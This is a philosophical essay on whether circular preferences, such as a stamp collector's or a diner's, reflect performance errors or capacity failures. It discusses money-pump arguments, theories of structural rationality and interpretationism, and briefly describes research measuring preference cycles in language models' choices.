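# Are Structurally Irrational Preferences Performance Errors or Capacity Failures?

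## What does it mean for preferences to run in a circle, and what is in dispute?

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle. A stamp collector has one if she prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. A strong tradition in economics and philosophy counts such preferences as irrational, but this can mean either that the collector is able to keep her preferences in order and slipped on this occasion, or that she lacks the ability. Philosophers have argued over the difference, and psychologists have tried to detect it in experiments on people. More recently, researchers have found similar cycles in the choices of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

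### Cycles and utility functions

The stamp collector example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. The collector strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if she rates A as better. She is indifferent, written A ~ B, if she rates them as equal in value. Nobody can strictly prefer both A to B and B to A.

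Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The collector's first two preferences therefore require A ≻ C, but she has C ≻ A instead, and she cannot have both. Every circle of strict preferences violates transitivity in this way, however many options it contains. Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a circle, as when a collector prefers A to B and B to C but has formed no view about A against C. The preferences in a circle must be held at the same time, so there is no circle if she held the first two on Monday and changed her mind by Friday.

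Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function *u*, which assigns each option a number so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when A ≻ B. No such function fits a cycle. The collector's preferences would require

*u*(A) > *u*(B), *u*(B) > *u*(C) and *u*(C) > *u*(A).

The first two inequalities give *u*(A) > *u*(C), which contradicts the third. No choice of numbers avoids this, because "greater than" is transitive. One simple way to build a utility function is to score each option by how many of the others it beats. If someone ranks three options from best to worst, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. In the collector's circle, each stamp beats exactly one other, so all three score 1. Equal scores would mean that she is indifferent, but she has a strict preference in every pair.

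In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) explains why economists care whether preferences cycle. A representation theorem proves that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could account for it. When an agent's preferences cycle, no single ranking of the options could account for them. A trader could also exploit her with a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leaves her with a sure loss.

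A careful agent can have cyclic preferences. In a 1987 example that the encyclopedia's entry on preferences attributes to Schumm, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its nicer green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its nicer blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the other two colors equally attractive. Each preference looks sensible, but together they form a cycle. This is possible because of how her indifference works. She likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2, yet finds each just as attractive as the red ball in box 3. Small differences often produce this pattern. If each cup of coffee in a series has one more grain of sugar than the last, someone who cannot taste a single grain will find each cup as good as the next, yet still taste the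 difference between the first and the thousandth.

### What kind of fault a cycle is

Andrews points out that an agent can satisfy every coherence axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Philosophers call an agent structurally rational if its attitudes fit together, whatever reasons support each one, and substantively rational if it responds correctly to the reasons or evidence it has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives examples of both substantive and structural irrationality. A man who intends to gamble his life savings on a horse race fails substantively because he has strong reasons against the bet, even though his attitudes may be consistent with one another. A woman fails structurally if she intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it. An observer can tell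 that something is wrong without knowing her chances of admission or whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

The same entry lists cyclic preferences among the plausible cases of structural irrationality, alongside contradictory beliefs and the medical student's failure to intend the means to her end. In each case, the fault lies in the combination of attitudes. Two people who know nothing about stamps can agree that the collector's three preferences do not belong together, even if they disagree about which one she should give up.

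The likeness is limited, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, whereas preferences are not true or false. Something else has to explain what is wrong with a cycle. The problem may be that a cycle gives no guidance to someone choosing among all three stamps, or that it exposes them to the money pump, but philosophers dispute both explanations. Some also reject the wider division, either because they reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind or because they think one kind reduces to the other.

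"Rational" is also ambiguous in another way. The philosopher Alan Millar (2001), in *Rationality and Higher-Order Intentionality*, distinguishes two uses of the word. People who call human beings rational animals are contrasting the rational with the non-rational, and their claim is about what kind of thing a human being is. People who call a friend's plan irrational are judging how well the friend is doing at something that he is the right kind of creature to do. Millar calls rationality in this second sense "evaluative rationality". It involves satisfying requirements, such as avoiding inconsistent beliefs, adopting new beliefs only when what you know entails or supports them, and not having a goal while doing nothing necessary to reach it. The requirement about new beliefs is substantive and the other two are structural, so evaluative rationality covers both kinds.

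A toaster that burns the bread has failed, but it is arational rather than irrational, meaning that standards of rationality do not apply to it. An agent can be criticised as irrational only if it is rational in the sense that contrasts with "non-rational", and philosophers disagree about how much that requires. On Millar's demanding view, anything with attitudes such as beliefs and intentions must be capable of deliberative thinking, which means it must be able to consider whether a proposition is true and to evaluate possible actions in the light of reasons. He takes this to mark a contrast with the minds of nonhuman animals.

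This kind of requirement makes it hard to say that an agent is irrational because it lacks an ability. An agent that lacks one narrow ability may still be a thinker with a specific defect, but an agent that lacks too much can no more be irrational than a toaster can.

### Competence and performance

The vocabulary for separating a slip from an inability comes largely from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that language in actual situations (performance). Recordings of ordinary speech contain false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence. Chomsky attributed these to factors such as distraction, shifting attention and limited memory, rather than to ignorance of the language.

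One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most people stumble over this phrase, but its meaning follows from the ordinary rules of English grammar: the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory, since a listener has to keep one clause open while dealing with another inside it. A reader can work the phrase out with pencil and paper.

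Applied to preferences, the distinction from grammar gives two diagnoses. An agent makes a performance error when it fails to meet a standard it still has the capacity to meet, and it has a capacity failure when it fails because it lacks that capacity. Suppose the stamp collector compared her stamps on three separate evenings and forgot her earlier verdicts, though her tastes never changed. If she sees the circle at once when shown the three verdicts side by side, and corrects one of them, her mistake looks like a performance error. It looks more like a capacity failure if another collector studies the same verdicts and understands each of them, but cannot find a way to put them in order, or changes one and soon produces a new circle.

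"Capacity" is broader than Chomsky's "competence", which meant a speaker's internalised knowledge of a system of rules. An agent might be able to keep its preferences coherent without having internalised any rule about them. But Chomsky also insisted that performance is evidence about competence and does not directly reflect it, and choices are related to capacity in the same way.

Frequent circular preferences do not by themselves show a failure of capacity. People may stumble over nested clauses every time they meet them and still be making a performance error. Transitive choices are also only weak evidence that someone has the capacity for transitive preferences. If someone with no preferences tossed a fair coin to choose within each of the three pairs of stamps, eight patterns would be equally likely and only two would be circular, so her choices would look transitive three times out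 of four.

A diagnosis also has to specify which capacity it concerns. The agent with the ornament boxes may be unable to detect a slight difference between two red balls, yet fully able to order things she can tell apart. Her failure would then be one of discrimination, and it is far from obvious that this is a failure of rationality. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences leaves open whether cyclic patterns in actual people are due to irrationality or to a lack of knowledge or discrimination that prevents people from being rational.

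The dispute is over whether an agent with cyclic preferences lacks the ability to form consistent ones or has that ability and failed to use it, and over what evidence could tell the two apart. Language models have made the question pressing because researchers can now count their cycles in bulk. Reported rates range from under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) to 15.3% for one of the models that *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested as judges of written answers. People already delegate decisions to such models, and how to fix a model that chooses in circles (more time to reason, retraining, or no longer treating its answers as preferences) depends on which diagnosis is correct.

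### How a language model makes a choice

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report a cycle in the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model. They asked it which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice the male athlete over the male executive, the male executive over the old woman, and, strongly, the old woman over the male athlete. The researchers presented each pair many times, in four wordings and in both orders, so the cycle is in how often the model made each choice rather than in three single answers. They use "preferences" to mean only that the model behaves as if it had rankings, and they make no claim about what happens inside it.

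The last step from the model's internal calculations to its answer is well understood. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply it to forced choices in which the model must reply with the single token "A" or "B". If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the probability of that token is

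P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens and τ is a setting called temperature. Suppose the other tokens have negligible probability and the logit for "A" is 1 higher than the logit for "B". The model then answers "A" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero.

The system can choose the most likely token every time, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein calls greedy selection in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), or it can sample, drawing a token at random weighted by the probabilities. In his example, a model continues the words "long explanations of AI are" with a probability of 0.4 for "dull" and 0.3 each for "fascinating" and "irrelevant". Greedy selection always yields "dull", while sampling yields it 40% of the time. The model then adds each new token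 to the text and computes the probabilities again, so a model that reasons before it answers makes its final choice with its own reasoning in the prompt.

Sampling alone can produce a circle. A model that leans only slightly towards one option in each of three pairs will sometimes draw the less likely answer in one of them, and the three answers can then form a cycle even when the leanings are transitive. Greedy selection, which always takes the most likely answer, removes that source of cycles, but others may remain. The model computes its logits afresh for each question, and softmax does not make the scores for A against B consistent with the scores for C against A. Because the architecture does not guarantee transitivity, Buchanan and Foster test for it. In their tests, on choices between investments with different returns and risks, the models were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive.

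Goldstein argues that systems that choose by predicting the next word are bound to have cyclic preferences when they face each choice in a separate conversation. The two positions, as stated, are compatible, because a model whose preferences cycle somewhere could still choose between investments without cycling.

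## Are cyclic preferences always irrational?

A preference cycle can be a performance error or a capacity failure only if it is irrational. The money pump is the best-known argument that cycles are irrational. A minority of philosophers and economists reply that some cycles are reasonable responses to the options.

### The money pump

Suppose the stamp collector owns stamp C and has $10. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay $1 for the stamp she likes better. A dealer who owns A and B makes her three offers in turn, and she accepts them all.

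| | Stamp | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | C | $10 |
| After swapping C for B | B | $9 |
| After swapping B for A | A | $8 |
| After swapping A for C | C | $7 |

She has her own stamp back and is $3 poorer. If her preferences stay as they are, the dealer can begin again.

She might object that she has these preferences but would never pay to act on them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so she must be willing to give up some sum, however small, to get it. The dealer can keep his charges that small if necessary.

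The money pump story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The department head then charges him $25 for each move to a job he prefers. Later writers have often adapted the pump, and Goldstein applies a version to language models.

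Davidson and colleagues used the pump to illustrate a more general argument. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others. They allowed that he might have good reasons for each preference, but thought that no reasons could justify all three together.

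### Can the collector avoid the loss?

An obvious objection is that she would foresee the loss. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the dealer will leave as soon as she declines one. She can then use backward induction, reasoning from the last offer to the first. At the third offer she would hold A and would pay for C, finishing with C and $7. So at the second offer she is choosing between B with $9 and C with $7, and she keeps B. At the first offer she is choosing between C with $10 and B with $9, so she takes B. She makes one trade, paying a dollar for a stamp she prefers, and is not exploited.

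Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) described another that works against agents who look ahead, because the exploiter persists when refused. But his backward induction argument relied on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) tried to avoid this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

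In the improved version, the dealer asks for his money at the start. He first offers to go away if the collector pays him $1. If she declines, he offers to swap her C for A, free of charge, and leave. If she declines that too, he makes a last offer to swap C for B, again free. She knows all this from the beginning and reasons backwards:

- At the last offer she would take B, because she prefers B to C.
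- At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between A and B, and would take A.
- At the opening offer she is therefore choosing between C with $9 and A with $10. She would give up a dollar to have C rather than A, so she pays.

She ends with C and $9, although she could have kept C and $10 by declining three times. Every choice that backward induction recommends here would end the dealing, so she never has to predict how she would behave after making a mistake. Gustafsson also extends the scheme so that an agent whose preferences stay the same when her wealth changes slightly pays more than a million dollars at the first step.

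Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that a rational person would refuse to trade once she realised what was going on, and asks why anyone should blame her preferences rather than her agreement to trade. This is a fair question about the original money pump. In the improved version, however, refusing every trade means turning down B at the last offer, even though B is free and she prefers it to the stamp she has.

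She might do that if she had resolved at the outset to keep C and stuck to her plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes several forms of it and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If she still prefers B when the last offer comes, keeping C goes against her preference, and her reason for making the plan no longer applies, since she will have $10 whichever stamp she takes. If making the plan changed her preferences, so that she now ranks C above both A and B, she avoids the loss only by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was the problem.

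The second half of this reply is convincing, but the first half is less so. A collector who keeps to her plan ends up a dollar richer than one who reconsiders at every offer, and she could take that as evidence that planning was the rational policy. Gustafsson assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open. Someone who assesses whole plans will reject that assumption, so the improved money pump will not persuade them.

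Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to meet such a dealer, because whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face. If her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are already defective.

### What the lost money reveals

That last reply would be odd if losing money were what made the collector irrational, since she may never lose any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that being exploitable is a sign of irrationality rather than what makes someone irrational. Only someone with full knowledge of her mind could inflict the loss, and it will almost certainly never happen. A man who believes he ought to stop smoking but doesn't intend to is also structurally irrational, though he isn't exploitable in any obvious way.

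Gustafsson's argument fits this view. In the improved money pump, paying the dollar is rational given the collector's preferences, and Gustafsson is criticizing the preferences themselves, so she would not fix the fault by refusing to trade with strangers. But if the loss is only a symptom, we still need to explain what the fault is.

### Preferences that cannot all succeed

In *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, Fink (2023) gives a general account on which a set of attitudes is structurally irrational when they cannot all succeed together. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention succeeds only if the person carries it out. For example, the belief that it is raining and the belief that it is not raining cannot both succeed, because one of them must be false.

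Preferences are harder because it is less clear what would make one successful. Fink treats a preference as a disposition to choose and derives its success condition from whatever attitude underlies that disposition. He considers two possibilities.

Suppose first that the collector simply desires A more than B. Fink assumes that behind such a desire stands some property that things can have more or less of, and that she would be inclined to drop the preference on learning that A does not have more of it than B. Goodness is a natural candidate, but he does not insist on it. Calling the property F, her three preferences succeed only if

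A is more F than B, B is more F than C, and C is more F than A.

If any two of these are true, the third is false, because "more F than" cannot be cyclic. So her preferences cannot all succeed.

Alternatively, her preference may be a conditional intention: if she is going to take either A or B, she intends to take A and not B. This intention fails if she takes B, and otherwise it does not fail, since taking A fulfils it and taking neither leaves it idle. So its success condition reduces to "not B". The whole cycle then yields

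not B, not C, and not A.

These can all be true, because she might take no stamp. Fink admits this is a drawback and fixes it by adding that she prefers having one of the stamps to having none, or believes she will take one. That gives the further condition "A or B or C", which makes the set contradictory. If she had an ordinary ranking instead, preferring A to B, B to C and A to C, the conditions would be "not B" and "not C", and she could satisfy them by taking A.

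Even with this repair, a collector who neither expects nor wants to take any of the stamps may hold circular conditional intentions without being irrational. Fink accepts this result, and it is not absurd. But it means that a circle of pairwise choices is not enough to show irrationality when the underlying attitudes are conditional intentions.

Fink also requires that the agent be able to detect the conflict. He considers someone who believes that 2 = 1 but lacks the conceptual or logical capacity to see that this is impossible. Her belief cannot succeed, but he thinks it would be unwarranted to call her irrational. More generally, he counts a person as irrational only if she could discover, using her full logical abilities, that her attitudes cannot succeed together. He also exempts anyone who justifiably believes that the resulting contradiction is true. So on Fink's account, a collector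 is not irrational if a capacity failure prevents her from seeing that her preferences conflict, but one who sees the conflict and cannot resolve it can still be irrational.

### Preferences that reasons cannot all support

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold that attitudes are structurally irrational when holding them together guarantees that at least one goes against the reasons available to the agent, whatever those reasons are. On this view, if the collector's reasons require her to prefer A to B and B to C, they cannot also support preferring C to A, so at least one of her three preferences must be unsupported.

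But reasons often permit an attitude without requiring it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is free to go to the supermarket or not, and knows that he can get there only by bicycle. His reasons permit him to intend to go, and also not to intend to get on the bicycle. If he does both, he is incoherent, even though no single attitude goes against his reasons.

Preferences seem especially open to this objection, because so many are matters of taste. Suppose the three stamps are good in different ways, and the collector's reasons leave her free to prefer either stamp in any pair. Then she may prefer A to B, she may prefer B to C, and she may prefer C to A. Each preference is permissible, and together they form a cycle.

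Kolodny and Lord have suggested that intending an end changes a person's reasons, so that taking the means is no longer optional. One could similarly reply about preferences that once the collector prefers A to B and B to C, she is no longer free to prefer C to A. That may be true, but the obvious explanation is that the third preference would clash with the other two, and the appeal to reasons was supposed to explain that clash. Fink avoids this difficulty because whether three preferences can succeed together does not depend on whether each is permissible. The doubts raised in the encyclopedia about accounts like his mostly concern other attitudes, such as degrees of belief.

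### The case for rational cycles

All these arguments assume that something has gone wrong. Baumann disagrees, and his main example has the same structure as Mr. S.'s three jobs. Fred is hungry and can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a veal saltimbocca for $6. He likes spaghetti better than pizza and saltimbocca better than spaghetti. A $2 difference in price hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does. So he prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca.

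Baumann puts numbers on what Fred gains or loses by each switch, and supposes that he prefers to switch whenever the total is positive.

| Switch | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The cycle comes entirely from the money column. Fred's gains and losses in taste sum to zero over the full cycle. If money worked the same way, its column would also sum to zero, and so would the three totals, so they could not all be positive. But Fred loses almost nothing each of the two times he spends $2 more, and gains a great deal by saving $4 at once. Baumann calls a criterion like this non-linear. He argues that preferences based on two or more criteria, at least one of them non-linear, may be cyclic without being irrational.

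A critic will say that Fred knows $2 and $2 make $4, and should give each step its share of the larger cost. That would amount to scoring each lunch separately and then comparing the scores, which always produces a ranking. Baumann denies that such scores exist. On his view, preference is a relation between two options at a time: a person can want a plate of spaghetti more or less than something else, but has no fixed amount of desire for it. Nothing is then wrong with any of Fred's three comparisons, and faulting him because they do not form a ranking would assume the principle in dispute.

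Fink's account does not straightforwardly imply that cyclic preferences are always irrational. If Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza because it tastes better, saltimbocca to spaghetti because it tastes better, and pizza to saltimbocca because it is cheaper, then all three preferences can meet their success conditions. Fink gets a contradiction from desires only if all three are based on a single property, such as being the better lunch overall. On the version with conditional intentions, Fred is irrational, because he is going to eat something, and whatever he eats, there will be another lunch he intended to have instead. Baumann accepts that Fred has no best option, but thinks that rationality then gives no guidance about which lunch to have, and that Fred should simply pick one.

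He also has a reply if the money pump works. He says that if Fred's preferences are acceptable on independent grounds, the pump shows at most that Fred is irrational in a way he can't avoid or be blamed for. This is weaker than claiming that Fred is rational.

Baumann's view has a drawback when the options involve chance. Suppose Fred can have one of two tickets. Either ticket gets him a lunch at the usual price, but which lunch he gets depends on whether he draws a card numbered 1, 2 or 3.

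| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti | Pizza |
| Second ticket | Spaghetti | Pizza | Saltimbocca |

Fred prefers the lunch on the first ticket whichever card comes up, so by the usual principle of dominance he should prefer that ticket. Yet both tickets give him the same chance of each lunch. Baumann concedes that preferring the first ticket would be implausible and concludes that dominance needs modifying for cyclic preferences, but he does not say how. Having to modify dominance is a serious drawback, because dominance is at least as compelling as transitivity.

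Even so, the disagreement covers only some cycles. Baumann still requires transitivity when preferences rest on one criterion or on several linear criteria. His example is Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann considers Kurt irrational. He also denies that a cycle can be rational if it includes both good and bad options, because a bad option would then have to be preferred to a good one. Both sides therefore agree that cycles like Kurt's involve a failure that needs a diagnosis.

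### Describing the options more finely

Some preferences only appear cyclic. Davidson and colleagues noted that a person might prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x later. They suggested treating x at the earlier time and x at the later time as different options, which removes the cycle.

Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. They have the last preference because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is visiting Rome. If we treat cowardly and non-cowardly staying at home as different options, this person has an ordinary ranking of four options, from best to worst: staying at home without cowardice, visiting Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home out of cowardice.

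Unfortunately, any preferences can be redescribed in the same way. Fred could distinguish pizza-compared-with-spaghetti from pizza-compared-with-saltimbocca, and do the same for the other lunches. His three preferences would then involve six different options, each appearing only once, so transitivity would not apply to them. Baumann points out that this defence of transitivity makes it trivial, because nobody's preferences could then be transitive in any interesting way either. The collector could likewise claim that C-after-paying-for-nothing is different from C and worse, and so refuse to be money-pumped.

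To block this, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. But Gustafsson thinks it is unreasonable to care for its own sake about what else was on the menu, so the pizza is the same outcome in both comparisons and Fred's preferences are still cyclic. Gustafsson treats the collector's aversion to being pumped the same way. Once she can no longer have C for free, that lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and it would be irrational to let it affect her choice.

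This restriction works, but it makes the charge of structural irrationality depend more on judgements about reasons than it first appeared to. Observers can agree that someone's preferences are cyclic only after deciding which options count as the same, and on Gustafsson's proposal that requires judging what it is reasonable to care about. Anyone who counts cycles in recorded choices also makes such a judgement, even if only by giving two options the same label.

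### More than one standard of rationality

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks the dispute rests on a mistaken search for one true theory of rationality. He borrows a distinction from the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik. Philosophers and psychologists tend to focus on the process, and call a belief rational if someone formed it for appropriate reasons. Economists focus on the outcome, and look for consistent choices that maximise expected utility. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness (roughly, reproductive success). Cyclic choices are therefore irrational by the economist's standard, but an animal that makes them may still be maximising its fitness.

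Veit therefore treats transitivity as an idealisation, to keep or drop depending on a model's purpose. Economists need it to assign utilities to options, but they may do better without it when predicting what people will actually choose, because models that assume transitive preferences often predict badly. He does not think anyone can determine in advance whether it is a good assumption.

This is sensible advice about models, and it explains why economists still teach transitivity after decades of contrary evidence. It is less helpful to Fred, who is choosing lunch and may want to know whether his preferences are rational. Even if transitivity predicts people's choices badly, that doesn't show they are right to violate it. Veit's pluralism is a stronger objection to anyone who calls a cycle a failure without saying by what standard. If an animal's circular choices maximise its fitness, it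 has made no error by the biologist's standard, so there is no performance error or capacity failure to explain.

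## What must an agent be like for its preferences to count as irrational?

A cycle can be a fault only in an agent that has preferences. Coin tosses between pairs of stamps can produce a cycle, but that doesn't make the coins irrational, because coins don't prefer anything. Having preferences seems to require some coherence, but if it required complete coherence, nobody could have cyclic preferences and a rule against them would forbid nothing.

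### Preference and length

Donald Davidson, whose 1955 paper with McKinsey and Suppes introduced Mr. S. and his three jobs, later doubted that anyone could clearly have cyclic preferences. In *Mental Events* (1970), he compared attributing attitudes to people with measuring the length of objects. Suppose a surveyor compares three rods in pairs and finds the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. She will suspect that she misread a result or that a rod expanded in the heat, rather than conclude that "longer than" is sometimes cyclic. If such results were common and no explanation held up, she would no longer know what it meant to assign a length to a rod.

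Davidson thought the same about preference. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), he wrote that he could not clearly say what should convince us that a man had cyclic preferences all at once, rather than by changing his mind. We can make sense of someone's preference only if we assume they have other attitudes that fit with it. An observer who sees the collector take A over B learns what she prefers only by assuming that she can tell the stamps apart, wants the one she takes, and would choose similarly in similar cases.

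One weakness of the comparison with length is that each rod has its own length, and "longer than" compares two such lengths, whereas Baumann denies that a person has a fixed amount of desire for a plate of spaghetti. His example of Fred, a hungry diner, also suggests that the background coherence Davidson requires is weaker than transitivity. An observer who knows that Fred ignores a $2 price difference but not a $4 one can predict that if the restaurant halves its prices, so that saltimbocca costs only $2 more than pizza, Fred will prefer saltimbocca and his preferences will no longer be circular. His original choices were circular, but they followed a pattern that supports such predictions, which is a good reason to call them preferences.

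Davidson's argument is a form of interpretationism, the view that people have whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of their behaviour assigns to them. David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. One of Lewis's constraints on the interpretation is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), applied a similar idea to a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knows nothing about the program can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and working out which move would be best. Dennett called anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict this way an intentional system, and he thought they could do so without first settling whether it "really"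 has beliefs and desires.

These philosophers' assumption that agents are rational is less generous than it sounds if, as Alex Worsnip argues in *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), interpreters need to assume only structural rationality, which requires an agent's attitudes to fit together. Suppose Tim intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge. An onlooker concludes that Tim believes there is beer in the fridge. If Tim's attitudes did not have to fit together, he might just as well believe that the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage. But the onlooker doesn't have to assume that Tim is sensible. Tim may be missing a child support hearing, and his belief about the beer may rest on a vague memory.

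### Commands that nobody could disobey

In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king orders the sun to set, but only at the hour when it will set anyway. Donald Hubin uses the king in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* to illustrate a fault that critics find in some theories of practical reason. Commands that nobody could disobey are trivial, and the same seems true of requirements of rationality that nobody could violate.

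Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, raises an objection of this kind against the empiricist tradition that descends from David Hume. It concerns the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends. In one of her examples, a woman resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If a person's end is simply whatever she most wants at the time, the woman's end has become getting away, and she follows the principle by leaving. She would have followed it whatever she did, so it could never have guided her. Korsgaard concludes that willing an end must involve a commitment that a person can have and still fail to act on.

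Transitivity also rules nothing out if Fred may count the pizza as a different option in each comparison, so Gustafsson restricts such redescriptions.

In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Lavin (2004) asks in what sense error must be possible for a principle to be a requirement. It might be enough that the principle rules something out. A stronger condition is that every agent subject to the principle must be able to break it. Lavin objects that this would leave no room for a perfectly rational agent, one whose actions are always correct, because principles it could not break would not apply to it. He thinks the underlying intuition is that each kind of practical thought has its own way of going wrong, and it does not follow that every thinker must be liable to go wrong in that way.

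Lavin's point matters for machines. A program that gives every stamp one fixed score, and always chooses the stamp with the higher score, cannot choose in a circle. If a standard applied only to agents that could violate it, transitivity would not apply to this program. It is more natural to say that the program, if it has preferences, meets the standard perfectly.

### The sceptical argument

Davidson's doubts about cyclic preferences and Korsgaard's demand that error be possible combine into an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "impossibilist skepticism":

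1. Nobody can violate the supposed requirements of structural rationality.
2. Nothing is a genuine requirement of rationality unless someone can violate it.
3. So the supposed requirements are not genuine.

If the argument is sound, nobody has ever been structurally irrational, so there are no structurally irrational preferences to classify as performance errors or capacity failures. According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Finlay and Wooram Lee defend the argument.

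In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023, first published in 2009) tests several versions of the instrumental principle against two conditions. He thinks that a command of reason must be logically possible to disobey, and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. People can easily disobey the command to take the necessary means to whatever they desire, but the command is not reasonable. A man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and can get one only by theft, should not steal it. The last version says that anyone who intends an end, and believes that some act is necessary for it, ought to intend the act or give up the end. This version seems beyond challenge, but Finlay argues that nobody can disobey it.

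His reason is that intending an end already includes intending to do what it takes. Suppose someone intends to spot the kitten on a dark floor so that they do not step on it, and believes that they must turn on the light. As long as they believe this, their intention to do what is necessary to see the kitten is an intention to turn on the light. They do not intend to startle the fish, even though they know that the light will also do that, because startling the fish plays no part in seeing the kitten. If they did not intend to turn on the light, they would not really intend to spot the kitten.

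Finlay explains apparent counterexamples in the same way. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then knowingly lights up has dropped his resolution, perhaps replacing it with a promise that this cigarette will be the last. He may still wish never to smoke again, but he no longer intends it.

This proof does not apply to preferences. Intending to spot the kitten includes a readiness to do whatever that takes, but preferring A to B does not include a readiness to do anything about C. The collector could be disposed to take A over B, B over C, and C over A without contradiction. Even a vending machine could have those three dispositions. To show that cyclic preferences are impossible, a sceptic would have to argue that three such dispositions can never all be preferences. This is the strongest form of Davidson's doubt, and ordinary cases make it hard to defend.

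Worsnip describes one such case. A philosopher is deciding how to spend his Saturday and compares his options two at a time. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television would seem callous. But he prefers television to working on the article, because he has had a long week and writing is hard. He never thinks about all three comparisons together.

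A sceptic could reply that the philosopher changes his mind as his attention moves, so he never has all three preferences at once. Finlay similarly suggests that when an intention slips a person's mind, the person may not really have it at that moment. But people keep most of their preferences while thinking about something else, or while asleep. If a preference lapsed whenever attention moved on, hardly anyone would ever have three preferences at the same time, and it would be odd to protect transitivity from violation by leaving it with nothing to apply to.

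The premise that a requirement must be possible to violate is more secure. Finlay asks only that disobedience be logically possible, so Lavin's objection to the more demanding condition does not apply. The premise also holds if principles of rationality are a basis for evaluative criticism and do not tell anyone what to do, as Joseph Raz, T. M. Scanlon and others believe, because criticism would be just as empty if nothing could ever deserve it. So the sceptical argument fails for cycles because of its first premise, which is false of them.

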